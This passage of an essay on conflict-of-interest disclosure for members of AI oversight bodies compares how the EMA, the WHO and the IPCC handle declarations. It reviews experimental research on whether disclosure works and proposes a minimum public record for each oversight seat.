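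Better evidence would be a record of who proposed the topic, who drafted each part and who did not participate, along with any objections from members without ties. Tucker and colleagues list the panel's "structural opacity" as one of four complaints, and that opacity makes the other three hard to settle.

### Three ways to handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues describe three approaches taken by other international bodies that have faced this choice for longer. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, puts its experts' individual forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

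A public database of disclosures lets outsiders find what officials missed. The UN's human rights rapporteurs, who are unpaid experts with outside support, make yearly public disclosures. UN Watch (2026), a campaign group hostile to many of them, compared these with American tax filings and grant records. It identified about $88 million in support and reported that the disclosures had omitted $11.8 million of it. Some of the gaps may be innocent. One rapporteur disclosed $120,000 from the Ford Foundation for 2022, while Ford's tax records showed a $500,000 grant, possibly covering several years, to the institute that hosted the work.

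The same example shows the drawback of publication, because UN Watch uses its findings to attack rapporteurs whose politics it opposes. Any published form will have some hostile readers. Thousands of experts accept publication at the medicines agency, so it does not seem to make recruitment impossible. However, many of them work for national drug regulators, which require disclosure anyway. An AI researcher with a good salary and no need for the seat may be quicker to refuse.

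The WHO's approach ties disclosure to a particular subject, so readers see the interests that matter for the decision at hand. Its weakness is that officials decide what is relevant and when to release it. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to protect them from outside pressure. *WHO and the Pandemic Flu "Conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) then reported that makers of flu drugs had paid some of the scientists who helped write the WHO's earlier pandemic guidance. By the time an independent review in 2011 criticised the secrecy but found no evidence that companies had swayed the WHO's decisions, many people had already drawn their own conclusions.

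Confidential review protects privacy best and encourages candid answers, but the public has to trust the reviewers. In March 2026 the IPCC's committee reported no conflicts among the people writing its next assessment. Journalists later looked at the 223 authors in the working group that assesses ways to cut emissions. Haas and Denker, in *Lobby-Skandal beim Weltklimarat?*, count 29, about one in eight, who had contacts with the oil and gas industry. The Guardian, working on the same investigation, found 20 cases of strong concern, according to the National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*.

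The IPCC replied that a professional affiliation alone is not a conflict of interest, and that its reviewers had resolved every potential conflict without referring anyone to the committee. That may be defensible, since hundreds of authors and reviewers check one another's drafts, but the IPCC did not explain what would count as a conflict. One of its authors, Mustafa Babiker, has worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco for two decades. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracownicy giganta naftowego piszą kluczowy raport klimatyczny?* reports that when a colleague asked him about this, he said he had declared it on his form. He had apparently followed the rules, but the public had no way to learn how the IPCC had weighed the tie. A second author also works for Aramco, but the IPCC lists him only under Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post.

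The UN's AI panel avoids that last mistake, because the biographies on the United Nations list include the technology companies that employ members. For the rest, Tucker and colleagues prefer the medicines agency's approach, and they are probably right. An AI panel has few members, so publishing 40 forms takes little work, and the members are all prominent, so most of their ties would become public anyway. The panel should also have a standing committee like the IPCC's to decide what to do about the interests members declare.

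### Whether disclosure works

One reason to publish interests is so that readers can allow for them, but experiments suggest that people are bad at this. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. The estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was high, and only some of the estimators knew this.

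| How the advisers earned money | Average advice | Average estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| From high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and the gap between the advice and their estimates grew by $2.67. But the advisers raised their advice by $4.00, so the estimates ended up $1.33 higher than when the conflict was secret. As a result, the estimators earned less and the advisers earned more.

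The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, and because they feel entitled to after giving fair warning. Their follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), supported the second reason. It found that people judged biased advice to be less unethical once the adviser had disclosed the conflict. Similarly, a panel member employed by Google could feel justified in arguing Google's case because everyone in the room knows who pays them.

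The coin-jar experiment differs from a scientific panel because its advisers were strangers who had no reputation to lose and could not avoid the conflict. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing Conflicts of Interest*, found that the harm from disclosure weakened when people gained experience and had a reputation to protect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported the result in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. The original finding shows that disclosure can backfire, but later work suggests that it often does not.

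Expert readers do not reliably make the right allowance for declared interests either. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review*, ran a trial with about 1,500 manuscripts at an American medical journal. Reviewers who saw the authors' declarations gave much the same ratings as reviewers who did not. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors marked down trials with industry funding even when the methods were rigorous. A member's declaration could therefore have no effect on readers, or lead them to dismiss sound work.

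Publishing declarations seems more useful for its effect on candidates. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to refuse it, so that they could report having none. This is the best experimental argument for publishing declarations, and it implies that organisations should tell candidates about publication before they apply, while they can still sell shares or decline a consultancy.

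Who discloses a conflict of interest also matters. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A panel's secretariat should therefore circulate members' interests before the meeting, so that colleagues do not have to react to a declaration face to face.

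None of these experiments tested the other use of published forms, which is to let journalists and rivals look for omissions.

### A minimum record

For any seat that oversees AI, an outsider should be able to find the following on one page:

1. What the holder can decide and see, how long the term lasts, and who can remove them.
2. The selection criteria, with the date on which the organisation settled them.
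3. How candidates came forward, and how many reached each stage.
4. Who made the choice, who could block it, and whether the chief executive or anyone else the seat oversees gave an opinion.
5. The reasons for the choice, including the selectors' answer to any serious objection they knew about.
6. The holder's main employer, and their jobs, contracts, grants and shareholdings from the past five years that bear on the work. Values can be in ranges, and grants should name the original funder.
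7. What the organisation decided about each of those ties, and the date and subject of every recusal since.
8. Who pays the holder and who funds the body, with amounts and conditions.

For an adviser with no power, the first, fifth, sixth and eighth items are probably enough. For a director or a member of a safety committee, all eight are reasonable, and none requires naming an unsuccessful candidate. The page should appear with the announcement and stay up for a few years after the person leaves, because questions about a decision often arise later.

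Some entries will have to stay secret, such as a recusal from a discussion of an unreleased model. The organisation should list these entries as withheld and give the general reason. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a recusal was withheld or never happened.
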